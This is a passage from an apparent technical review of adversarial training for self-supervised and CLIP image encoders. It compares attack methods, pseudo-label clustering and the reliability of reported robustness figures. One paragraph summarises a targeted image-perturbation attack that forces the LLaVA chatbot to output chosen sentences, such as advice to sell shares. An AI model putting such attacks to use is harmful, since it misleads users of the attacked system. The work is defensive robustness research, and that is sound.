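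AdvCL, a contrastive method, also trains on cluster pseudo-labels. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* compares two versions on CIFAR-10. AdvCL scored 42.57% under AutoAttack with pseudo-labels from an encoder trained on ImageNet, but 37.46% when that encoder was trained only on CIFAR-10. The lower score is about the same as that of ACL, which uses no pseudo-labels.

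In all these methods, a wrong pseudo-label can train the network toward a wrong answer. Wrong pseudo-labels do less harm in SwARo, which uses them only to direct the attack. An error can waste a perturbation, but the encoder still trains on two views of the same image. The same is probably true of CGACL, if its training loss follows DeACL's. Both methods should therefore tolerate more pseudo-label errors than the semi-supervised results suggest.

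### Clustering with an encoder that is still learning

The encoder determines the clusters, and the clusters determine the attacks that train the encoder. A weak encoder could therefore produce poor clusters and badly aimed attacks, which would do little to improve it.

Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) studied a stronger version of this loop in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*. DeepCluster alternates between grouping an encoder's representations with k-means and training the encoder to predict each image's cluster. The encoder could make this task trivial by putting almost every image in the same cluster. DeepCluster prevents this by refilling empty clusters and drawing training images evenly from all clusters. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) found these measures unnecessary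 in an updated version that used spherical k-means.

Despite its circularity, DeepCluster improved as it trained. Even an untrained network's representations contain some information, since a classifier built on them reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%. The clusters matched the true classes more closely as training continued. Caron and colleagues compared each epoch's clusters with the previous epoch's using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. This score levelled off below 0.8, so many images kept changing cluster, but this did not disrupt training.

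SwARo is less exposed to collapse than DeepCluster because its training loss does not reward the encoder for predicting clusters. Its main risk is poor targets early in training, which it reduces by warming up with untargeted attacks for 100 epochs. The warm-up takes little compute, but the first clusters still come from an immature encoder. Wahed and colleagues found that clean accuracy was still about nine points below its final value after 200 epochs. With 1,000 clusters, this probably matters little for SwARo.

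CGACL starts clustering only after its clean stage, so its first clusters should be much better. That stage takes 7.4 hours on CIFAR-10, more than half of the total training time.

CGACL then recomputes the clusters every epoch with the encoder it is making robust, which brings back some of the circularity. The purity figures come from SimCLR encoders, so they describe the initial clusters. Purity could fall later, because adversarial training usually makes representations less accurate on clean images. Keeping the original clusters would avoid this, but their centres would become outdated as the encoder changed. A compromise would be to keep each image in its original cluster and recompute only the centres.

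DynACL++, an extension of DynACL, avoids the loop by clustering only once, after contrastive training. It computes the pseudo-labels with the encoder's clean batch normalisation, then trains the adversarial version on them for 25 epochs with the TRADES loss. Adding this stage to ACL raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.62% to 43.24%. This suggests that an encoder's own clusters can be good enough to train on, but DynACL++ does not use them to choose a target for the attack.

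### Unbalanced data and missing classes

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have equally large classes, which suits k-means because it tends to form clusters of similar size. On unbalanced data, it may split a common class into several clusters and merge rare classes into one. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, show that several self-supervised losses, including SimCLR's under some assumptions, have the same bias toward clusters of similar size, so better representations may not solve the problem.

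In one experiment, training SimCLR on ImageNet with each batch drawn from only eight classes instead of 960 lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 11.2 points, even though every image still appeared equally often over the full training run. More false negatives probably contributed, since about one negative in eight now had the anchor's class. They cannot be the whole explanation, because VICReg, which has no negatives, lost 17.7 points with two classes per batch.

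Class imbalance also makes random targets worse, because on average more of them have the anchor's class. If one class contains half of the images and nine others share the rest equally, two random images have the same class 28% of the time. For an anchor from the large class, a random target has the same class 50% of the time. If k-means splits that class into many clusters, choosing the target from a different cluster will exclude few of these same-class targets.

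STL-10 poses a problem because some of its unlabelled images come from outside the ten labelled classes. An attack might move a dog towards a cluster of bears. This target is correct in that a bear is not a dog, but the final classifier has no class for bears, so the perturbation may not bring the image closer to any of its decision boundaries. The purity of 0.76 doesn't measure how common this is, because it is calculated only from labelled images.

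CGACL evidently works despite these extra classes, since its largest AutoAttack gain over DeACL with a ResNet-18 is on STL-10. The additional images may even help by giving the attack more varied directions.

Images from outside the labelled classes can do more harm when their pseudo-labels are training targets. Uesato and colleagues added web photographs to CIFAR-10, choosing those that a classifier most confidently assigned to one of the ten classes. Increasing the number of photographs from 100,000 to 200,000 raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 59.41% to 62.18%. With 500,000, accuracy fell to 58.04%, which they attribute to the larger share of images that belonged to none of the classes.

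## Keeping the untargeted attack and changing the training

Untargeted attacks may already be good enough for training, and the weakness may be in how training uses the perturbed images. Several methods support this explanation by keeping the attack untargeted but changing the images it starts from or the loss used to train on its outputs. DynACL, for example, scores 7.4 points higher than ACL under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without using clusters or targets.

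### AdvCL's attack on the whole image

In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) wanted an encoder that stays robust when the final classifier learns only from clean images. They noticed that the earlier methods RoCL and ACL perturb augmented views, which may be small crops with altered colours, while an attacker at test time perturbs the whole photograph.

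Their method, AdvCL, leaves both augmented views clean and perturbs the original image x, which becomes a third view. A fourth view, x_h, contains only the image's high-frequency part, which is fine detail such as edges and texture. To make it, AdvCL applies a Fourier transform, removes the components near the centre of the spectrum, and transforms the rest back. The attack then looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\text{con}}\big(\tau_1(x),\,\tau_2(x),\,x+\delta,\,x_h\big)$$

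where τ₁(x) and τ₂(x) are the augmented views. This multi-view loss adds up the contrastive loss over every ordered pair of views of the same image. The attack therefore moves the perturbed image away from three positives instead of one, but it still has no target.

Fan and colleagues compared several sets of views on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a linear classifier trained on clean images. The last row shows the full method.

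| Views in the contrastive loss | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One augmented view perturbed, one clean | 77.07 | 42.12 |
| Both augmented views perturbed | 73.12 | 42.48 |
| Two perturbed and two clean augmented views | 74.22 | 43.51 |
| Original image perturbed, two clean augmented views | 80.17 | 50.19 |
| The same, with the high-frequency view | 80.85 | 50.45 |

Perturbing the original image instead of the augmented views raises PGD accuracy by almost seven points and clean accuracy by six. The high-frequency view adds less than a point to either. The larger gain may not come from the attack itself, because switching to the original image also trains the encoder on whole, unaltered photographs, which the first three versions do not. Adding the clean original as an extra view, while still perturbing the augmented ones, would separate the two effects.

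### A second attack that uses the clusters

AdvCL also trains on pseudo-labels from ClusterFit, an existing method that runs k-means on the representations of an encoder trained beforehand. Fan and colleagues mostly used a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier φ on top of the new encoder f learns to predict each image's cluster number c, and the full objective is

$$\min_{f,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\max_{\delta} L_{\text{con}}(\tau_1(x),\tau_2(x),x+\delta,x_h) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\max_{\delta_{ce}} L_{\text{CE}}\big(\phi(f(x+\delta_{ce})),\,c\big)$$

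with λ = 0.2. Both perturbations stay within the usual budget.

AdvCL builds two perturbations of each image, each from a separate maximisation. The first, the contrastive attack, does not use the clusters. The second raises the cross-entropy loss L_CE for the image's own cluster, just as ordinary PGD raises the loss for the true class. This attack uses the clusters but is still untargeted, because it moves the image away from its own cluster without targeting another. AdvCL keeps three sets of batch-normalisation parameters, one for each kind of perturbed image and one for clean views.

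The next table shows what the pseudo-labels contribute. The final row averages the loss over five clusterings, each with its own linear classifier.

| Encoder that supplied the clusters | Number of clusters | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.73 | 48.89 |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 80.34 | 50.10 |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 79.52 | 49.21 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | 2 | 79.72 | 50.09 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | 10 | 79.93 | 50.12 |
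| SimCLR, ImageNet | 500 | 78.96 | 49.03 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 | 80.85 | 50.45 |

The pseudo-labels add at most 1.6 points of accuracy under PGD and 3.1 on clean images. Without them, AdvCL still beats ACL by six points under PGD at the same clean accuracy, so most of its robustness doesn't come from the pseudo-labels. With only two clusters, moving away from one means moving towards the other, so the second attack is effectively targeted. PGD accuracy with two clusters is almost identical to that with ten.

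Removing ClusterFit removes both the second attack and the classification loss, so the table doesn't separate their effects. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* gives a similar estimate of their value. Its basic model, CoreACL, uses two clean views and one perturbed view, with no pseudo-labels or high-frequency view. CoreACL scored 78.90% on clean images and 50.27% under PGD, compared with 81.35% and 51.00% for AdvCL, and its epochs took about half as long.

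AdvCL's lead over ACL shrinks from 7.6 points under PGD to 3.4 under AutoAttack. The comparisons of views and clusters include only PGD accuracy, so the contributions of each could be smaller under AutoAttack.

These results also cast doubt on the rerun of AdvCL in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, where switching to clusters from a CIFAR-10 encoder lowered AutoAttack accuracy by five points. The rerun's clean accuracy was only 73.23%, whereas Fan and colleagues got about 80% with clusters from CIFAR-10 and 77.73% with no clusters. Poor pseudo-labels therefore probably don't explain the whole drop. Overfitting is another possibility, since AdvCL did worse after 1,000 epochs than after 400 in the A-InfoNCE experiments.

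### Weakening the augmentation during training

DynACL deals with the same mismatch in another way. It still attacks augmented views, but makes the augmentation milder as training proceeds.

Strong augmentation causes two problems for adversarial training. First, it makes training images look unlike test images, so robustness learned on one may not carry over to the other. By one statistical measure, the gap between training and test images is six times as large with SimCLR's augmentations as with those used in supervised adversarial training. Second, crops from images of different classes can be identical, for example when both come from completely black areas. At a budget of 8/255, an attacker can turn two images into the same image unless they differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value. Unaugmented CIFAR-10 images of different classes always differ by this much, but strongly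 augmented ones sometimes don't.

Simply using weaker augmentation throughout doesn't solve this, because contrastive learning needs strong augmentation to learn useful representations. Halving the strength raised ACL's AutoAttack accuracy from 37.62% to 41.79% but cost some clean accuracy. DynACL instead starts at full strength and reduces it in steps:

$$s(t) = 1 - \Big\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \Big\rfloor \frac{K}{T}$$

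Here t is the current epoch, T is the total number of epochs, and K is the number of epochs between steps. With T = 1,000 and K = 50, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. At full strength, a crop may keep as little as 10% of the image's area. Halfway through, it must keep at least 55%, and in the last 50 epochs more than 95%. Over the same period, the weight of the clean loss falls from 1 to about 0.37, and the weight of the adversarial loss rises to about 1.63.

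These are the CIFAR-10 results with and without the weakening schedule and the final pseudo-label stage of DynACL++, starting from ACL:

| Weakening augmentation | Pseudo-label stage | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 79.32 | 40.44 | 37.62 |
| no | yes | 77.40 | 45.48 | 43.24 |
| yes | no | 77.41 | 48.40 | 45.04 |
| yes | yes | 79.81 | 49.21 | 46.46 |

The pseudo-label stage raises ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.6 points, but DynACL's by only 1.4. The benefits of pseudo-labels and weaker augmentation evidently overlap, perhaps because both bring training closer to the final task. After the augmentation has been weakened, the pseudo-labels improve clean accuracy more than robustness.

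The third row also includes the changing loss weights and two techniques from BYOL, a stop-gradient and a slowly updated second encoder. Holding the loss weights equal lowers DynACL++'s score under AutoAttack by 1.7 points. A version of DynACL++ with a constant schedule scored only 40.76%, so the schedule appears to matter most.

DynACL reaches 45.04% robust accuracy with an untargeted attack and no clusters, compared with 46.23% for supervised adversarial training in the same comparison. Not knowing the classes lowered robustness by only about one point here, although the supervised network was seven points better on clean images. The robustness gap is larger on CIFAR-100 (19.25% against 23.27%).

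These gains do not require more computation. DynACL took 29.4 hours on one GPU, compared with 32.7 for ACL and 105 for AdvCL. DynACL's robustness also kept improving for 2,000 epochs, while the supervised network began to overfit after about 100.

### When a few labels are available

After further adversarial training with labels for 1% of CIFAR-10, DynACL++ reached 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack and ACL reached 45.65%. With labels for 10%, they reached 48.56% and 45.47%. WSCAT (Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training), presented at CVPR in 2025, is also designed for data with few labels. It uses the labels earlier, building its perturbations from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images.

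### Identity confusion

An alternative to changing the images is to change how the loss treats the perturbed views. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* does this with its method, A-InfoNCE, because an attack that works well can give the encoder conflicting training signals.

An attack may move the perturbed view of a cat close to a dog in the same batch. Training then pulls the clean cat towards its perturbed view, and so towards the dog. But the dog is also a negative, so training pushes the cat away from it. The paper calls this conflict identity confusion. A targeted attack could make it worse, since its purpose is to move a view towards another image.

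One remedy is to treat the perturbed view as a weaker positive. Ordinary training moves the clean and perturbed views towards each other equally. A-InfoNCE replaces their similarity with

$$\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z, z^{adv}) = \alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z, z^{adv}) + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z^{adv}, z)$$

where the bar means that only the first vector moves and the second stays fixed. The value of the similarity does not change, only how the two views share the movement. At α = 0.2, the clean view makes 20% of the movement and the perturbed view makes 80%. At α = 0.5 the loss is the ordinary one. At α = 1, where only the clean views move, every image collapsed to the same vector. Accuracy also began to fall below 0.2, so the clean view should still move a little. The full method raises α towards 0.5 as the two views get closer during training.

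This change would not alter RoCL's attack, even if the attack used the new similarity. The change only multiplies the perturbed view's gradient by a positive number, which does not affect PGD. Any gain must therefore come from the training.

The other remedy treats perturbed views as hard negatives for the images they have moved towards. It weights each negative by its similarity to the anchor, so training pushes the most similar negatives away most strongly. It then subtracts an estimate of the false negatives' share to correct for them.

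| Training loss | RoCL clean | RoCL PGD | AdvCL clean | AdvCL PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.84 | 38.98 | 81.35 | 51.00 |
| Weaker positives | 87.63 | 41.46 | 82.37 | 52.33 |
| Hard negatives | 84.14 | 40.00 | 81.34 | 52.61 |
| Both | 85.69 | 42.96 | 83.15 | 52.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the combined loss raises accuracy under PGD by 4.0 points for RoCL and 1.7 for AdvCL. On CIFAR-100, the gains are 4.1 and 1.1. Weaker positives raise RoCL's PGD accuracy by 2.5 points and its clean accuracy by almost four without changing the type of attack. TARO, which gave RoCL's attack a target, gained about the same under PGD but only half as much on clean images.

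In a further test on AdvCL, correcting for false negatives without the similarity weights gave 76.93% accuracy on clean images and 50.01% under PGD, both lower than with the ordinary loss. The weights alone gave 51.61% under PGD, and adding the correction raised this to 52.96%. The correction therefore helps only when used with the weights, probably because the weights so heavily emphasise near neighbours, many of which belong to the anchor's own class.

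### Untargeted attacks on CLIP

CLIP lets researchers test untargeted attacks on a much larger encoder. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained with a contrastive loss on 400 million images and their captions so that matching pairs get similar vectors. CLIP can classify an image without further training, known as zero-shot classification, by comparing the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

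Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, which makes the image encoder robust without using any text or labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the copy being trained, FARE minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The attack pushes the image's vector as far as possible from its clean value, and training brings it back. Neither uses negatives, clusters or targets. As in DeACL, the clean value comes from a fixed encoder, so a perturbed view cannot pull it towards the wrong image.

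Training on images alone also preserves CLIP's ability to match images with text. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's vector moves by 5% of its length, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1. FARE uses squared distance instead of cosine similarity because many systems built on CLIP also depend on the length of the vector.

The natural comparison is TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues, whose attack raises the cross-entropy loss for an image's true class among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. This attack is also untargeted, but it uses labels. Schlarmann and colleagues used each method to train on ImageNet for two epochs, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table shows results for the large ViT-L/14 encoder, trained and attacked at 4/255. The attacked accuracies come from the first two attacks in AutoAttack, and the last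 two columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked | Other datasets clean | Other datasets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

TeCoA was trained with ImageNet labels, and on ImageNet it is 11 points more robust than FARE. On the other datasets the two are about equally robust, and FARE is seven points more accurate on clean images. Training with labels helps mainly when the final task uses the same classes, and on average it adds little robustness to an encoder meant for unknown tasks.

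FARE does worse than TeCoA when the attack is stronger than the one used in training. With a training budget of 2/255 and a test budget of 4/255, FARE averaged 20.5% on the other datasets, compared with 27.0% for TeCoA.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested whether untargeted training protects against targeted attacks. They used LLaVA, a chatbot that sees images through CLIP, and tried to make it output one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell shares. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps at 4/255. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original CLIP, and none did with FARE, which was trained only on untargeted attacks at 4/255. Forcing an exact sentence is hard, so an attacker who only wanted a wrong description might do better.

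### Better training with FARE's attack

LORE, the method of Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, keeps FARE's attack exactly and changes only the training. FARE can lose a lot of clean accuracy early on, especially with budgets of 8/255 or 10/255. LORE adds the constraint

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

which limits how far the vector of a clean image may move. A small extra network decides how strongly to enforce this limit for each image. Khodabandeh and colleagues report higher robustness than FARE with a fixed penalty on the same movement, at similar or better clean accuracy. The improvement comes from the constraint and not from a theoretical guarantee of good behaviour on clean images. At ρ = 0.1, the guarantee allows a cosine similarity to change by up to 0.63.

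Other successors change the distance measure or the part of CLIP they protect. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes Sim-CLIP, which trains with cosine similarity, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that the text encoder needs protection too.

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARE, which combines FARE and TeCoA. CARE trains one encoder with each method, encourages the two to agree on clean images, and averages their weights into a third. With ViT-L/14 at 4/255, it scored 47.1% on ImageNet under attack and averaged 34.5% on the same 13 other datasets. Both figures are higher than for FARE or TeCoA alone, although neither attack used in training has a target. On the smaller ViT-B/32, CARE was more robust than TeCoA on the other datasets but three points less robust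 on ImageNet.

### Moving away from a caption

One possible weakness of untargeted attacks on CLIP is that they do not specify precisely enough what to move away from. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) used another model to write a caption of about 50 words for each training image. Their method, QT-AFT, gives the attack more information but still no chosen target. It adds a second term to FARE's loss that moves the perturbed image away from its own caption and towards the other captions in the batch.

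FARE's attack uses no text, but it still removes much of an image's similarity to its caption. On average, a clean image had a cosine similarity of 0.313 to its caption. TeCoA's attack lowered this to 0.203, FARE's to 0.157 and QT-AFT's to 0.091.

With the medium-sized ViT-B/16, FARE averaged 22.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on 16 datasets. Adding class names to its loss raised this to 23.3%, and adding captions raised it to 25.8%. The added term is used in both the attack and the training loss, so the gains may not come from the attack. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports gains on 16 datasets from a related idea. It also reports that perturbations built against a simple text comparison may fail to fool CLIP when richer descriptions replace the original text.

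The advantage of captions was less clear with ViT-L/14. On 12 datasets, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% under attack and FARE 25.5%, though QT-AFT was 2.6 points better on clean images. FARE's lead under attack comes from PCAM, a set of medical images with only two classes. FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM both with and without an attack, which suggests that it assigns nearly every image to the same class. Without PCAM, the averages under attack are 24.3% for QT-AFT and 23.5% for FARE.

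## How far the robustness figures can be trusted

Adding a target to an untargeted attack that was already fairly strong changed accuracy under attack by less than five points on CIFAR-10. PGD can overstate an encoder's robustness by much more than that. When Kim, Ha and colleagues tested RoCL, its accuracy was 42.89% under PGD and 27.19% under AutoAttack, a gap of almost 16 points.

### What AutoAttack runs

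AutoAttack counts a test image as correctly classified only if none of its four attacks causes a misclassification. Two are versions of PGD that take 100 steps per run. One of these is untargeted and raises the cross-entropy loss, while the other uses a different loss and targets each of nine wrong classes in a separate run. The third attack is FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack.

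Both PGD versions start with a step size of twice the budget, or 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. At fixed checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving it, they resume from the best point found so far.

Changing an attack's loss matters more than changing its step size. Croce and Hein averaged accuracy under attack over 43 robust classifiers. With the cross-entropy loss, their step rule lowered the average only from 54.84% to 54.00%. The same step rule with the new loss lowered it to 48.53%.

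In testing, targeted PGD was also stronger than untargeted PGD on 35 of 36 classifiers across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it tried nine classes in turn while the untargeted attack made only five attempts. A training attack usually has time for only one target per image, and without labels it has no list of classes to choose from.

### How PGD accuracy can be too high

Gradient masking means that PGD fails to find damaging perturbations that exist because the model's gradients are misleading. Large class scores alone can cause it. The classifier that gave a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for lorry would make the same predictions if all its scores were multiplied by 100. But the probability of "dog" would fall to about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient would then be exactly zero. PGD can use a tiny gradient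 because it keeps only the sign, but a zero gradient doesn't change the image.

AutoAttack's targeted PGD avoids this by raising

$$-\frac{s_y - s_t}{s_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_{(3)}+s_{(4)}\big)}$$

where s_y is the score of the true class, s_t that of the target, and s₍ₖ₎ the k-th highest score. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the loss doesn't change.

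Croce and Hein found that untargeted PGD overstated the robustness of a published CIFAR-10 defence. The defence's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under untargeted PGD and 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective.

Feature scattering, which builds its training perturbations without labels, was also much less robust than reported. Its reported accuracy was 60.6%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 36.64%. Its accuracy was 64.42% under untargeted PGD and 37.29% under targeted PGD, so almost all of the overestimate came from the choice of attack.

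RoCL's accuracy was 15.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so AutoAttack succeeded on more than a third of the images on which PGD had failed. The adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues fell only three points below its published figure, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Longer PGD runs probably wouldn't close RoCL's gap, since going from 20 to 100 steps lowered its accuracy by only half a point in the original tests.

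This pattern is consistent with gradient masking but doesn't prove it. RoCL may have usable gradients that lead an untargeted attack towards a class that is hard to reach, while a targeted attack finds an easier one. RoCL's accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four attacks would help separate these explanations. If Square Attack did more damage than the gradient attacks, masking would be the likely cause.

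The choice of attack changes the ranking. RoCL beats ACL by 3.5 points under PGD but loses to it by 8.8 points under AutoAttack.

### Attacks with and without a target

These are the changes in CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percentage points, when a method with a target replaces one without a target. All the encoders are ResNet-18s, tested with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a linear classifier trained on clean images.

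| Comparison | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwARo against RoCL | +3.67 | −2.94 | not measured | Training loss, batch size, attack step size, twice as many epochs |
| TARO on RoCL | +1.92 | +2.48 | +0.76 | Optimiser, number of epochs, final classifier's settings, possibly the λ term |
| TARO on ACL | −1.51 | +0.34 | −0.16 | The ACL baseline was a published checkpoint |
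| CGACL against DeACL | +3.02 | +0.14 | +4.78 | Clean-stage settings, λ, length of adversarial stage, probably batch normalisation |

Only CGACL has a large gain under AutoAttack, but some of that gain may come from the other differences. TARO's gains with SimSiam and BYOL were much larger, but the untargeted attacks with those two methods had no negatives and gave weak results.

SwARo's AutoAttack accuracy is missing and is hard to estimate from its PGD accuracy, because the gap between the two was 3.4 points for ACL but 15.7 for RoCL. A gap in that range would put SwARo between about 22% and 34% under AutoAttack, which could be well below or well above RoCL's 27.19%. SwARo's PGD results also have problems, including accuracies that rise as the budget increases.

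Some of the other differences are too small to interpret. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about half a percentage point from the choice of images alone. Both of TARO's robustness changes on ACL are smaller than that.

### The same method with different scores

The baselines vary between papers by more than most of the gains. Here are the published scores for RoCL and ACL, again for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10:

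| Method | Figures from | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | Kim and colleagues (original) | 83.71 | 40.27 | – |
| RoCL | Kim, Ha and colleagues (TARO) | 78.14 | 42.89 | 27.19 |
| RoCL | Zhang and colleagues (DeACL) | – | 39.54 | 23.38 |
| RoCL | The A-InfoNCE paper | 83.84 | 38.98 | – |
| ACL | Jiang and colleagues (original) | 79.76 | 30.31 | – |
| ACL | Kim, Ha and colleagues (TARO) | 79.96 | 39.37 | 35.97 |
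| ACL | Wahed and colleagues (SwARo) | 80.91 | 41.39 | – |
| ACL | Zhang and colleagues (DeACL) | – | 42.87 | 39.13 |
| ACL | The DynACL paper | 79.32 | 40.44 | 37.62 |

RoCL's PGD accuracy varies by 3.9 points and ACL's by 12.6. TARO's 2.5-point gain on RoCL is smaller than the variation in RoCL's accuracy. SwARo trails RoCL in every version, by 1.7 to 5.6 points.

The drift is sometimes smaller. For DynACL, Seo and colleagues got 48.48% accuracy under PGD and 45.56% under AutoAttack, both within about half a point of the original figures, although clean accuracy was two points lower.

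Seo and colleagues also report standard deviations, which is unusual. CGACL's deviation under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is only 0.01 points, or one test image. Separately trained networks rarely agree so closely, so the repeats may have covered only the final classifier. Seo and colleagues copied DeACL's CIFAR-10 figures from its paper, which gives no deviation. On STL-10, where both methods have one, CGACL scored 66.09 ± 0.30 and DeACL 58.50 ± 0.69 under AutoAttack, so the gap there is unlikely to be due to chance.

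### Labels in every accuracy figure

These encoders were trained without class labels, but every accuracy figure depends on labels, which are used to train the linear classifier, craft the test attack and compute the final score. Each figure measures the encoder and one particular classifier together.

Changing the classifier on top of the encoder can change the result by more than a new attack does. Training the classifier on adversarial images raised RoCL's PGD accuracy by seven points and more than doubled the gap by which SwARo trailed RoCL. The classifier can also mask gradients. Multiplying its weights and biases by 100 would multiply every score by 100, with the same effect on PGD as before, even with the encoder unchanged. Learning rate, weight decay and training length all affect the size of those weights, so a fair comparison needs the same settings for both encoders.

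A figure computed with labels also measures robustness on only one task. An encoder that robustly separates cats from dogs may not robustly separate breeds of dog, and a CIFAR-10 score would not show this.

### Measuring an encoder without labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska measure how far an attack can move an image's representation. Their unsupervised PGD replaces the classification loss with a distance d between representations. The untargeted version moves the image away from its own clean representation:

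$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t}\, d(f(x^t), f(x)))\big)$$

The targeted version moves it towards another image x_j:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t}\, d(f(x^t), f(x_j)))\big)$$

Both start from a random point inside the budget, which the untargeted version needs to get a useful gradient.

A raw distance means little, since one encoder may spread its representations more widely than another. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore compare it with distances between clean images:

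- The universal quantile is the share of random pairs of clean images that are closer together than the attacked image is to its original. At 99%, the attack has moved the image further than the distance between almost any two photographs.
- The relative quantile is the distance left to the target, divided by the starting distance. At 20%, the attack has covered four fifths of the way.
- Breakaway risk is the chance that an attacked image ends up closer to a randomly chosen image than to its own original.
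- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images that are still closer to their own original than to any other image in the dataset.
- Overlap risk involves two images, each attacked towards the other. It is the chance that the attacked version of the second image is closer to the first image than the first image's own attacked version is.

These measures count an attack as successful if it moves the representation of one cat image close to that of another, even if no later classifier would make a mistake. Petrov and Kwiatkowska defend this choice by arguing that an image should always resemble its own imperceptibly altered copy more than a different photograph. That is a reasonable standard for an encoder with no fixed task, but it is stricter than classification accuracy.

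The measures can also rank encoders differently. Among six self-supervised encoders without adversarial training, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk (34.30%) but the highest breakaway risk (0.414%). The measures depend on gradient attacks, so gradient masking can distort them too. As a check, Petrov and Kwiatkowska used random noise to calculate guarantees that don't rely on an attack finding the worst perturbation.

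### Three attacks on MoCo v2

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then fine-tuned MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder with a ResNet-50, using three attacks. One was targeted, one was untargeted, and the third raised MoCo v2's contrastive loss over a whole batch. Where this table gives a quantile, the attacks took 50 steps with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255.

| Measure | Better if | Original MoCo v2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Contrastive loss |
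|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, linear classifier | higher | 67% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Relative quantile, targeted attack | higher | 20.51% | 62.79% | 64.83% | 71.65% |
| Universal quantile, untargeted attack | lower | 99.90% | 75.35% | 30.35% | 3.40% |
| Breakaway risk | lower | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | higher | 0.00% | 17.00% | 35.60% | 64.40% |
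| Overlap risk | lower | 91.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

All three attacks made the encoder more robust, but the targeted attack was weakest or tied for weakest on every robustness measure, and it gave less protection even against targeted attacks. The untargeted attack made the encoder more robust at the same clean accuracy, so the difference isn't simply a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The contrastive attack produced the most robust encoder on these measures but lowered clean accuracy by another three points.

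Petrov and Kwiatkowska also tested impersonation. In this attack, someone has access to a public encoder but not to the private classifier built on it. They alter a photograph of a cat until its representation is close to that of a chosen dog, and hope that the classifier is fooled too. The attack needs no labels beyond the choice of dog, although scoring it takes a labelled classifier. These are its success rates:

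| Attack steps | Original MoCo v2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.20% | 18.91% | 15.67% | 15.20% |
| 10 | 62.78% | 60.15% | 56.27% | 54.59% |
| 50 | 76.43% | 76.22% | 71.79% | 71.89% |

With 50 steps, training on targeted attacks gave almost no protection against impersonation, which is itself a targeted attack. The other two kinds of training lowered the success rate by less than five points. However, after adversarial training, the successful images had stronger distortions, which a person checking them could notice.

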